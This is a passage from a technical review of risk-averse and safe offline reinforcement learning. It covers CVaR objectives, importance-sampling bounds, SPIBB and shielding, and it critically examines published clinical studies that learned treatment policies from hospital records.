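Moghimi and Ku remove this mismatch by training directly for static risk. Their method covers all spectral measures, and it adds the total reward so far and the current discount to the state, as the budget method does. A table-based method can try every starting budget, but a neural network would need too much time. Moghimi and Ku therefore alternate between two steps. For CVaR they are:

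1. Read the return at the edge of the worst fraction α off the critic's quantiles for the starting state, and use it as the budget b.
2. Train the policy to maximise the average of b − max(b − return, 0)/α, with b fixed.

Neither step can lower the objective if carried out exactly. Moghimi and Ku prove that the scores improve steadily and converge in finite problems where the learner can act in the environment. They do not extend the proof to fixed datasets, where the critic's quantiles are less accurate and errors in them also set the budget incorrectly.

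The method can converge to a suboptimal policy. Suppose that 15% of patients in the relapse example relapse instead of 10%, and that the initial policy gives those who relapse the safe drug. The worst tenth of patients then gain 0 years, so the budget b is 0. With that budget, the safe drug has no shortfall after a relapse, while the risky drug sometimes falls short by 2. The policy therefore keeps the safe drug, the budget stays at 0, and the CVaR never improves. The risky drug would have given a CVaR of 0.55, but the learner would need a budget of 1 to find it.

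Moghimi and Ku tested two versions of a static-risk algorithm for fixed datasets. One adds TD3+BC's pull towards recorded actions, and the other imitates the records while giving more weight to actions with a good risk-adjusted value. The tests used a simulated asset whose price tends to return to a long-run average, with α = 0.2. On data from an expert's training, the TD3+BC version had about the same CVaR as CODAC but a better mean, so the advantage of optimising static risk on good data is mainly that it gives up less of the average for the same protection. On random data, both versions did better than CODAC and O-RAAC. When Moghimi and Ku compared static and iterative risk within one algorithm that could gather its own data, the iterative policies were again more conservative.

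These tail estimates are also more reliable than most, since they come from 10,000 simulated runs.

### Choosing between recorded habits

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) addresses the weakness of O-RAAC's corrections. An imitated action can lie close to the edge of the recorded data, and a correction can then push it outside. For example, if doctors never gave a dose above 3, adding a correction of 0.25 to an imitated dose of 3 gives a dose outside the data. The paper proves that whenever the policy puts some probability on a region where this can happen, it will take unrecorded actions at a positive rate, however accurate the imitation is.

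RAMAC has no separate correction. Its main version uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and turns it into an action in a series of small steps. Such models can reproduce several distinct habits without averaging them. The whole network minimises

imitation loss − η × CVaR

where η sets the importance of risk. With doses of 1 and 3 in the records, the CVaR term can make the dangerous dose less frequent, and the imitation loss discourages the dose of 2 that nobody gave. The imitation loss also resists this change, because it is lowest when the policy prescribes both doses as often as the doctors did. A hospital would need a large η to abandon a common but dangerous habit, and a large η weakens the protection against unrecorded doses.

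Fukazawa and colleagues also prove bounds on how far CVaR can change when the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. Such bounds are tight only for very small departures. If a new policy changes the outcomes of 1% of patients, the average of the worst tenth can move by up to a tenth of the full range of outcomes, and if it changes the outcomes of 10%, those patients could make up the entire worst tenth.

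On D4RL robot tasks with random penalties, they report consistent gains in CVaR at 0.1 over earlier methods, with competitive mean returns on most tasks. These tasks are the type O-RAAC introduced, in which penalties are frequent, so the gains are better evidence about frequent penalties than about rare disasters.

### How much the scores depend on the test

O-RAAC and CODAC share a benchmark, so O-RAAC's original scores can be compared with those Ma and colleagues obtained when they reran O-RAAC. The table shows CVaR at 0.1 on medium data.

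| Robot | O-RAAC, original test | O-RAAC, run by Ma and colleagues | CODAC trained for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | **214** | 91 | −27 |
| Walker2d | 751 | 663 | **902** |
| Hopper | **1,416** | 768 | 976 |

O-RAAC wins on two of the three robots by the original scores, but on one by the later scores. On Hopper, the difference between O-RAAC's original and later scores is three times as large as the gap by which it trails CODAC in the later test.

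Differences in procedure may explain part of this. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the policy in the simulator at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the best CVaR. Each test had 20 runs, so the worst tenth was two runs. They then tested the chosen version on 100 new runs, so lucky draws in the selection do not inflate its final score. But the selection used information that an offline learner would not have. Ma and colleagues likewise set CODAC's penalty weight by running policies in the environment, and they name better selection methods as future work.

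Even 100 test runs provide little data on disasters. The worst tenth contains only ten runs, and an accident with a 1% chance of happening in each run would be absent from 37% of such tests. Training each method five times shows how much the learned policies differ, but it does not make an accident more likely to appear in any one policy's test.

A hospital has no simulator in which to choose λ, κ or α this way. It would have to treat patients with a series of candidate policies, including bad ones, until enough patients had been harmed to estimate the tail of the outcome distribution.

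## Guarantees of doing no worse than current practice

A hospital that cannot test policies in a simulator might accept a more modest guarantee, that a new policy will do no worse than its doctors do now. A guarantee of coming close to the best possible policy may not ensure this. In the infected-patient example, pessimistic value iteration guaranteed a recovery rate within 21 percentage points of the best policy's 74%, so the rate could be as low as 53%. That is much worse than the roughly 70% who already recover if doctors give each first-day drug to half of their patients.

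A learner can guarantee doing no worse than the current policy with any amount of data, because it can always return that policy. This guarantee matters most where mistakes take a long time to show. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that the outcome of a treatment may be known only after several years, so a bad update could do harm for that long.

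### Importance sampling

To compare a new policy with the old one, the hospital has to estimate the new policy's average return from records collected under the old one. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the classic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment is more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

Suppose doctors give the bold treatment (8.6 healthy years on average) to 20% of patients and the steady one (7 years) to 80%, for an overall average of 7.32. A proposed policy would give the bold treatment to 60%. Each bold patient's weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each steady patient's is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If 10,000 records match these averages, the 2,000 bold patients gained 17,200 years and the 8,000 steady patients gained 56,000. The estimate for the new policy is

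(3 × 17,200 + 0.5 × 56,000)/10,000 = 7.96

For a course of several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

estimate for one patient = return × Π π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t)

where π is the new policy and π_b the doctors' policy. The average of these estimates is correct in expectation, provided that the doctors sometimes took every action the new policy might take. The method also works when the recorded state leaves out part of the patient's true condition, as long as the doctors' choices depended only on what was recorded.

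But products of ratios grow quickly. Ten ratios of 3 multiply to 59,049. Jiang and Xie give an error bound of order V_max × √(Cᴴ log(1/δ)/n), where C is the largest ratio at any step, H is the number of steps and V_max is the highest possible return. They illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions, which the old policy chose between by tossing a coin. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action for ten steps, importance sampling can use only the runs in which the old policy took that action all ten times, about one in 1,024. With 1,000 runs, there is a 38% chance that none qualifies, in which case the estimate is zero. Yet those runs contain about 5,000 records of each action, enough for a good estimate if the evaluator uses the fact that the state never changes.

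Small changes to the policy are much easier to evaluate. If no action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely, the importance weight after ten steps is at most 2.6.

### A lower bound despite enormous weights

An estimate of 7.96 could still be too high by chance, so the hospital needs a lower bound. Standard bounds depend on the largest possible weighted return. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested several of these bounds on a 20-step control task, using 100,000 runs with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return exceeded a billion, although the largest observed was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million on the policy's average return, which is useless because that average must be between 0 and 1.

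Their remedy was to cap every weighted return at some value c. Lowering the highest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one. If Ȳ and V are the mean and variance of n capped returns, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is at least

Ȳ − √(2V log(2/δ)/n) − 7c log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

A low cap c discards real returns, but a high one enlarges the last term. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. On the control task, the sample average was 0.191 and the bound was 0.154. In the hospital example, no weighted return can exceed 30, so c can be 30. The bound at δ = 0.05 is then 7.67 years, which is above the doctors' 7.32.

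### Testing a policy before adopting it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned such bounds into a complete procedure. The user sets the lowest acceptable average return, usually an estimate of what the old policy achieves, and an accepted risk of error δ. The algorithm then

1. searches a fifth of the records for one promising policy
2. computes a lower bound on that policy's average from the other four-fifths
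3. returns the policy if the bound is high enough, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

If there is no solution, the hospital keeps its old policy. The search must not use the held-out records, or it would favour policies that happen to perform well on those records by luck.

On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the version with the bound above never changed the policy with 50 runs. It found improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when the search considered only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. Two other versions, one using a t-test and the other a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the records), needed less data, but their error rates are only approximate.

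The procedure limits the chance of returning a bad policy, but it does not guarantee that 95% of the returned policies are good. If 100 hospitals each tested a candidate that was worse than current practice, up to five on average would adopt theirs, and every adopted policy would be bad.

The risk of error also accumulates when a hospital repeats the procedure. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one error in k rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, if a hospital updated its policy every month, the upper bound on this chance would reach 60% after a year.

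### Constraints on side effects and on the tail

The test compares only averages. The proposed policy passes because its average of 7.67 exceeds 7.32, but it also raises the share of patients who get no healthy years from 1% to 3%. The worst-off tenth of patients would average 2.8 years instead of 4.8.

Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, let the user forbid such results. The user states each kind of behaviour to avoid as a constraint, and the algorithm returns a solution only if it can show with high confidence that every constraint holds. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies the framework to policies with several rewards, such as survival and avoiding rare treatments. One of its methods computes an importance-sampling bound for each reward and requires each bound to be at least the old policy's recorded level. With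 d rewards, each test gets an error risk of δ/d, so the total risk is at most δ.

Satija and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids where an agent had to reach a goal quickly without stepping into pits. A learner that maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards often did worse than the old policy on at least one reward, however much data it had. The constrained methods did worse than the old policy in fewer than 10% of cases, the limit the researchers had set, except when they loosened one method's restriction on policy changes.

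A constraint can also apply to the tail, because importance sampling can estimate the whole distribution of returns. The share of patients with a return of at most x is an average too, in which each patient counts as 1 or 0:

share at or below x = average of weight × 1[return ≤ x]

In the example, 100 of the 10,000 patients had no healthy years, all of them on the bold treatment, so the estimated share under the new policy is 3 × 100/10,000 = 3%. Returns can only be 0, 4, 6, 8 or 10 years, so four such shares describe the whole distribution. If a total 5% risk of error is split equally among them, the same kind of inequality gives upper bounds of 4.3% for no healthy years and 14.2% for at most four. In the worst case these bounds allow, the worst-off tenth consists of the 4.3% of patients who have 0 years and another 5.7% who have 4, for an average of 2.3 years. A hospital that required this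 average to be at least 4.8 years would reject the policy.

These bounds hold for returns from a course of any length, but the weights grow with the number of steps, as they do for the average return.

### Penalising the variance of the estimate

Instead of testing one candidate at the end, a learner can take the uncertainty into account while it searches. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, do this for single decisions, such as which advertisement to show. In terms of returns, their method maximises

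average weighted return − λ × √(V/n)

where V is the variance of the weighted returns and no weight may exceed a limit M. They derive the penalty from a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once. With a penalty large enough for that bound, the learner chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. If the old policy is among the candidates, the guarantee for the chosen policy is at least as high as the one for the old policy. In practice they choose λ and M by validation on logged data.

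V measures how uncertain the estimate is, which can be very different from how much patients' outcomes vary. Suppose doctors give 90% of patients a common drug that adds 4 or 10 healthy years with equal probability, and 10% a rare drug that always adds 7. Both drugs average 7 years.

| Policy | Variance of patients' outcomes | Variance of weighted returns | √(V/n) for 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
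| Always the common drug | 9 | 15.4 | 0.12 |
| Always the rare drug | 0 | 441 | 0.66 |

A penalty on the variance of outcomes favours the rare drug, because every patient who takes it gets the same result, whereas counterfactual risk minimisation favours the common drug, because only a tenth of the records involve the rare one and each of those has a weight of 10. Despite its name, counterfactual risk minimisation is pessimistic about limited data rather than risk-averse.

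The method also depends on how the hospital scores outcomes. If it counted years lost as positive numbers and minimised them, a policy that never made any of the recorded choices would get the best possible score, because its weight would be zero for every patient and its estimated loss and variance would therefore both be zero. Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by shifting the scores so that the worst outcome counts as zero and every other outcome as a gain.

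### Copying the doctors where records are few

Importance sampling ignores the recorded states, which makes it wasteful for long courses of treatment. Laroche and colleagues instead estimate transition probabilities from the records and limit where the policy may change. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), works as follows:

- If an action has at most N records in a given state, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the old one did.
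- The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.

Suppose doctors treated 60% of patients in some state with drug A, 30% with drug B and 10% with drug C, and only C falls below the threshold. The new policy gives C to 10% of patients and the better of A and B to the other 90%. A few lucky cures cannot lead it to give C to everyone, but it cannot stop using C either. A variant lets the policy use rarely recorded actions less often than the doctors did. It loses the formal guarantee, but it was usually safer and better in the experiments.

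Buckman and colleagues note that methods which penalise every departure from the recorded policy may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. SPIBB lifts its restriction on an action once the action's count in the data passes N, so with unlimited data only actions that doctors never take stay restricted.

The method needs the doctors' probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that a guarantee relative to the true old policy still holds when the learner estimates that policy from the same data, and reports little loss in performance.

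### How large the threshold has to be

With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy's average return is at most ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2SA × 2ˢ/δ)) − estimated improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible size of a return. Leaving out the estimated improvement and solving for N gives

N = 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2SA × 2ˢ/δ)

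Satija and colleagues also built a model of sepsis treatment with 750 states, 25 actions and γ = 0.99, from the records of 20,954 patients. If the return is 1 for survival and −1 for death, a loss of 0.1 means about five more deaths per 100 patients. At ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 17 billion records for each combination of state and action. No combination would have nearly that many, so the algorithm would copy the doctors everywhere, and the guarantee would hold only because treatment had not changed.

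The factor 2ˢ comes from allowing any action to lead to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, avoid it by treating each transition as a chain of yes-or-no steps, in which the patient either moves to the first state or not, then if not, to the second or not, and so on. This changes the proof but not the algorithm. The logarithm becomes log(8S²A²/δ), which lowers N for the sepsis model to about 790 million. They acknowledge that even a problem with 100 states needs more than 10 million records per combination.

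In experiments, researchers treat N as a hyperparameter and choose values such as 5 or 20. Laroche and colleagues used both on a grid with 25 states, four actions and returns between 0 and 1. At N = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an upper bound on the loss of about 128, which guarantees nothing because the loss on this grid cannot exceed 1.

The method nevertheless did well on that grid, where the old policy's average return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each. An ordinary learner improved on the old policy on average, but the worst 1% of its policies did far worse than the old one, sometimes even with large datasets, because some actions remained rare. With SPIBB at N = 20, even the worst 1% were safe. They call the average return of the worst 1% CVaR, but it measures the risk from an unlucky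 dataset rather than the risk to an individual patient, so a policy that does well by this measure can still have a disastrous outcome for one patient in twenty.

The benefit of SPIBB depended on how good the old policy was. In random problems where the old policy was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and an ordinary learner performed better and was also safe. Where the old policy was close to the best, as it would be in a hospital with good doctors, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of datasets.

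*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a limit on the total change in each state, where changes to uncertain actions count for more. The policy can then change slightly even where data are scarce. Nadjahi and colleagues report clear gains over earlier methods, but Wienhöft and colleagues warn that the soft version's guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

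### Forbidding actions that lead to danger

SPIBB assumes that the old policy is safe to copy. If doctors occasionally used a dangerous treatment and the dataset has few records of it, the new policy will use it as often as they did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, a rule that forbids actions likely to lead to an unsafe state.

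The user lists unsafe states, such as organ failure, and target states, such as discharge. The user must also know which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are. The algorithm puts a margin of √(log(2/δ_T)/(2n)) around each estimated transition probability, where n is the number of records of the action in that state and δ_T is the total risk of error divided by the number of possible transitions. It then works backwards to find the lowest probability, within these margins, of reaching a target before an unsafe state:

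Q(s, a) = min over allowed probabilities of Σ P(s′|s, a) × V(s′)
V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. The shield allows an action only if Q(s, a) is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

Suppose a treatment leads to organ failure in 2% of recorded patients and to discharge in the rest, the model has ten possible transitions, and the total risk of error is 10%. With 1,000 records, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the worst case is 7.1% and the shield allows the treatment at θ = 10%. With 100 records, the worst case is 18% and the shield blocks it. At θ = 1%, even a treatment with no recorded failures would need about 26,500 records to be allowed.

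In the combined method, the shield first changes the old policy by dividing the probability of forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded policy, so it guarantees doing no worse than the shielded policy rather than what the doctors do now. If the shield forbids a valuable treatment that has too few records, average results could fall below current practice.

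The safety guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that after any allowed action, some way of continuing keeps the risk below θ. The learned policy may continue differently, and the shield ignores risks already taken. Suppose a patient could go home safely today, or stay for a treatment with a 5% daily risk of organ failure. At θ = 10%, the shield allows the treatment every day, because the patient could always go home the next day. A policy that continued the treatment for ten days would cause organ failure in about 40% of patients.

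Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, training on 1,000 datasets of each size. Shields helped most when data were scarce and made little difference when datasets were large. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

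The old policies in these tests were half random, or 95% random in one problem, so a shield had many dangerous actions to remove. The shielded methods also had information that the others lacked about which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible. A shield would probably add less to the practice of experienced doctors, who already avoid the most obvious dangers.

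## Conservative policies learned from medical records

Researchers have used patient records to train policies for treating sepsis, sedating people in intensive care, setting ventilators and matching donated livers to recipients. In almost all of this work, the reported benefit is an estimate of what would have happened, because no doctor used the policy to treat anyone.

Two methods produce most of the estimates. Weighted importance sampling is importance sampling that divides by the sum of the patients' weights instead of the number of patients. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a critic on the records to predict the return of the new policy, then averages the predictions. The critic's estimates depend on its other estimates, so the errors that distort offline learning can distort the evaluation too.

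Both methods can be checked against the doctors' actual results, which are in the records. A method that gets the doctors' average return wrong deserves little trust when it scores a new policy. Several of the studies below fail this check.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known early program, the AI Clinician (Komorowski et al., 2018), recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes its method as policy iteration, a standard way of finding the best policy in a model with a finite number of states and actions. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of a later sepsis study, the 2018 paper concluded that the program's treatments were better on average than human clinicians'.

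Jeter and colleagues questioned that conclusion in 2019, after examining the treatments the program proposed for individual patients. Yu and Huang report that such evaluations were still debated in 2023, and that learned sepsis policies usually agree with doctors but sometimes recommend treatments doctors rarely choose. These treatments have the fewest records, and later researchers cited the danger of overrating them as their reason for using conservative methods, most often conservative Q-learning (CQL).

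### Two estimates that disagree

In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) used CQL to choose doses of the sedative dexmedetomidine. The drug may help prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care, but there are no clear guidelines on the dose. The policy chose a dose every six hours, between 0 and 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The reward was −1 if delirium occurred and 1 at the end of a stay without it. The researchers trained the policy on data from 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul and also tested it on 274 admissions in Salzburg.

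They evaluated it with both methods:

| Patients | Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Doctors | −0.051 | 0.283 |
| Seoul | CQL | 0.390 | −0.475 |
| Salzburg | Doctors | −0.436 | −0.251 |
| Salzburg | CQL | 0.186 | 0.923 |

For Seoul, the two methods disagree about which policy is better.

The importance-sampling estimates for the CQL policy are too imprecise to be of much use. An average stay had 17 decisions, and a patient gets substantial weight only if the doctors gave the dose the policy recommended at almost every one. The effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate) was 3.3 for the 2,531 admissions in Seoul and 8 for the 274 in Salzburg. The 95% interval for Salzburg runs from 0.005 to 2.667, although no stay can have a return above 1.

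Fitted Q-evaluation gives much narrower intervals, but it fails the check against the doctors' results. Delirium occurred in 32% of the Seoul admissions. If each admission with delirium scores −1 and each one without it scores +1, the doctors' average return would be 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 before discounting and somewhat less after it. The importance-sampling estimate of 0.283 is consistent with this, as expected, because evaluating the doctors' own policy requires almost no reweighting. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates −0.051, which is about 0.33 too low. That error is three-quarters as large as the 0.44 improvement it estimates for the new policy. Across five test sets split from the Seoul data, the fitted Q-evaluation estimate for the doctors ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the importance-sampling estimate stayed between 0.270 and 0.292.

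The learned policy recommends roughly half the doctors' average dose. In the records, patients who developed delirium had received higher doses of the drug than those who did not (0.236 versus 0.153 micrograms per kilogram per hour). Doctors may have raised the dose because a patient was already becoming agitated, in which case the high dose was a sign of approaching delirium rather than its cause. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors could bias the results and want larger evaluations before any prospective study.

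### An average return that looks impossible

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied CQL with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 to steroid dosing in sepsis, where the value of steroids is disputed. They trained the policy on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital, and tested it on 372 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. Each day for up to a week, the policy chose one of ten dose levels, from none to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent.

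The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. A second version added up to 0.10 a day for improving organ function and up to 0.05 a day for falling blood sugar. Fitted Q-evaluation gave an average return of 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors in the Boston data, and 1.82 and 1.71 in the eICU data. If the whole gain of 0.10 in Boston came from survival, it would mean about five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

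These returns are too high for the rewards described. In the Boston data, 38.6% of patients died, so survival and death contribute 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.228 to the doctors' average. Seven days of the largest possible daily bonuses would add 1.05, for a total of 1.28. That total is generous because it assumes every patient's organ-failure score improved by at least four points every day, when the median starting score was only six. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, the doctors' score is too high by at least 0.56, an excess more than five times the reported gain.

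Another problem is that the study excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, who would provide the most direct evidence on whether withholding steroids is safe. Their absence matters because the study's policy differs from the doctors' mainly by giving steroids less often. On the first day in the eICU data, doctors gave steroids to 47% of patients, while the policy would have given them to 22%.

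Zhang and colleagues also show that patients with higher predicted returns survived more often. This correlation could appear even if the critic's predictions reflected only how ill each patient was, and not which dose was best.

### The best of 300 models

Before either of these studies, Kondrup and colleagues had used CQL to choose ventilator settings in intensive care. Their program, DeepVent, received its main reward when a patient survived to 90 days and smaller rewards when vital signs improved. They reported that it scored better than doctors under fitted Q-evaluation and that its settings stayed within ranges considered safe.

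Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, applied the idea in the operating theatre, where anaesthetists have to decide when to stop the ventilator and when to help patients breathe by hand as they wake from general anaesthesia. The policy decided every second whether to ventilate, using ten measurements such as airway pressure, oxygen level and heart rate. The reward subtracted points for low oxygen, pauses in breathing, and rises in heart rate, blood pressure or airway pressure. The data covered 14,306 operations at one Korean hospital and 406 at another.

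The researchers trained 300 models on different random splits of the data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound under fitted Q-evaluation. In the internal test, this bound was 0.185, while the upper bound for the anaesthetists was −0.406. At the second hospital, the bounds were 0.506 and 0.154.

Choosing the model with the highest bound brings back the optimizer's curse. If each bound independently had a 5% chance of being too high, about 15 of the 300 would be too high, and those would be more likely to be chosen. The models share most of their data, so their errors are not independent, but the 95% guarantee for a single model still doesn't carry over to the best of 300. The anaesthetists' score is also odd. The study describes 0 as the mean policy value of the cohort, and the internal test cases were a random sample of that cohort. If the description refers to the anaesthetists'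 average, their score should have been close to 0.

The study also has evidence taken directly from what happened to patients. When an anaesthetist's actions differed from the policy's for longer, the patient's oxygen level, heart rate or blood pressure tended to be outside its normal range for longer. The correlation was 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.22 at the second. But the study measured both durations in seconds, and patients took between 2 and 20 minutes to wake. A slower awakening leaves more time for both, so they could be correlated even if the choice of ventilation made no difference.

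### Matching livers to recipients

In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026) evaluated a policy by comparing its choices with known outcomes instead of estimating its return. They applied CQL with λ = 0.1 to national registry data on 43,595 Americans waiting for a liver between 2017 and 2022. Each time the registry recorded a new score for the severity of a patient's liver disease, the policy could wait, transplant an available organ, or remove the patient from the list. The reward for the final outcome was 1 for a successful transplant or a recovery without one, −1 for death or becoming too ill while waiting, and −4 for a transplant that failed within a year, since that organ could have saved someone else. Each decision to wait also earned points if the patient's severity score then fell and lost points if it rose.

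On a fifth of the patients, held back for testing, the policy

- avoided 73% of the transplants that had failed
- gave a transplant to 93% of the patients whose real transplant had succeeded
- found a donor for 47% of those who died or became too ill while waiting.

A conventional model that predicts transplant failure from patient and donor characteristics avoided about as many failures (72%) but kept only 78% of the successful transplants. It found donors for more of the patients who were lost while waiting (59%). A rule that transplants whenever the severity score reaches 15 kept 95% of the successes but avoided only 7% of the failures.

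A patient counts towards the 93% if the policy chose an earlier transplant with a different liver, and nobody knows how that operation would have gone. The 47% also counts operations that never happened, so none of these percentages is a survival rate.

Some of the offers in the data are invented. The registry recorded the liver each patient finally received but not the ones their doctors had turned down. For each earlier point in a patient's wait, the researchers randomly picked a liver of the right blood type that had become available at about that time and assumed the doctors had declined it. CQL's penalty is based on what doctors did in each situation, so here it depends on decisions that may never have occurred.

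The policy also used more livers than were available. Under it, test patients received about 6,900 transplants, compared with 5,334 in reality, because several patients could be offered the same liver. A further simulation removed each liver from the pool once someone had received it, but patients still received about 7,400 transplants under the policy. Melehy and colleagues warn that supply in this simulation was still far less restricted than in reality, and they do not intend the model for use in its present form.

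One result is based on observed survival. Among transplants that took place, patients whose operation the policy would have approved lived longer than the others, including within the group classified as high-risk by an established score. The policy can therefore identify some poor matches, but this does not establish that patients would live longer if it were used to decide which transplants to perform.

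### A policy that mostly agrees with doctors

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed their method to change as little as possible. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid through the kidneys, and doctors differ about when to start and stop them. The study covered 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by adults who needed extra oxygen. The policy chose each day whether to give the drug, for up to eight days. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

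The researchers compressed 243 measurements into 60 states, so that each state had thousands of records. They then combined two conservative methods. Batch-constrained Q-learning ruled out actions that doctors seldom took in a given state, and a pessimistic model steered the policy away from states and actions with uncertain estimates. Where the two choices had similar estimated outcomes, the policy left the decision to the doctors.

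It did so in 36 of the 60 states, recommended what most doctors already did in another 22, and recommended the opposite in only two. The researchers trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it with weighted importance sampling on 6,805 stays from 2019. Among test patients who passed through either of the two states, the estimated death rate was 2.2% under the policy, compared with 3.8% under the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

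This evaluation is the most convincing of those based on estimated outcomes. The test patients came from a later year, and the researchers compared settings across ten splits of the older data to avoid relying on a lucky one. They estimated that 6.2% of patients died under the doctors' treatment in 2019, which matches the real figure. That check is fairly easy to pass with importance sampling, but the fitted Q-evaluations of dexmedetomidine and steroids did not pass a similar one.

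The estimate calls for caution because a two-fifths cut in deaths would be strikingly large for a change in the timing of a familiar drug. Doctors may also have made their choices in those two states for reasons that the 60-state summary left out. The finding is still specific enough to test, since it concerns one decision about one drug in two kinds of patient.

### OVISS, a prominent study without a conservative objective

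*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025), known as OVISS, is the most prominent recent study of this kind, but it did not use a conservative objective. Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure and usually receive norepinephrine first. Doctors can add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little evidence about when to start it. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy that chose each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere in the United States.

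According to The Bottom Line, the algorithm was fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that can select actions doctors never took in a given state, and it included no penalty for doing so. The review calls this a possible concern where safety is critical.

The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Its average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with an interval of 15 to 52. On the 628 California test patients alone, the difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

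The scoring makes these points hard to interpret. The Bottom Line lists the rewards as −20 for death, 1 for each hour of survival, 3 for improving organ function, and 1 each for better blood pressure, lower lactate and less norepinephrine. On survival and death alone, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores 24, the same as one who leaves intensive care in good health after 24 hours. About 41% of the external patients died, so the penalties for death lowered the average score by about 8 points. If the difference of 31 is on this scale, most of it must come from the hourly rewards.

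In the headline result, a separate analysis of deaths, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower in hours when the doctors' action matched the policy's, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is only an association, because doctors chose each patient's treatment. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91), spaced decisions two hours apart, or gave the parts of the reward equal weights.

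The association would disappear if some unrecorded factor were linked to both matching the policy and dying, each with a risk ratio of about 1.46. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, name several candidates, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also object to the simple rules used for comparison, all of which did worse than the doctors. One rule started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas a threshold of 0.25 would be closer to current guidelines.

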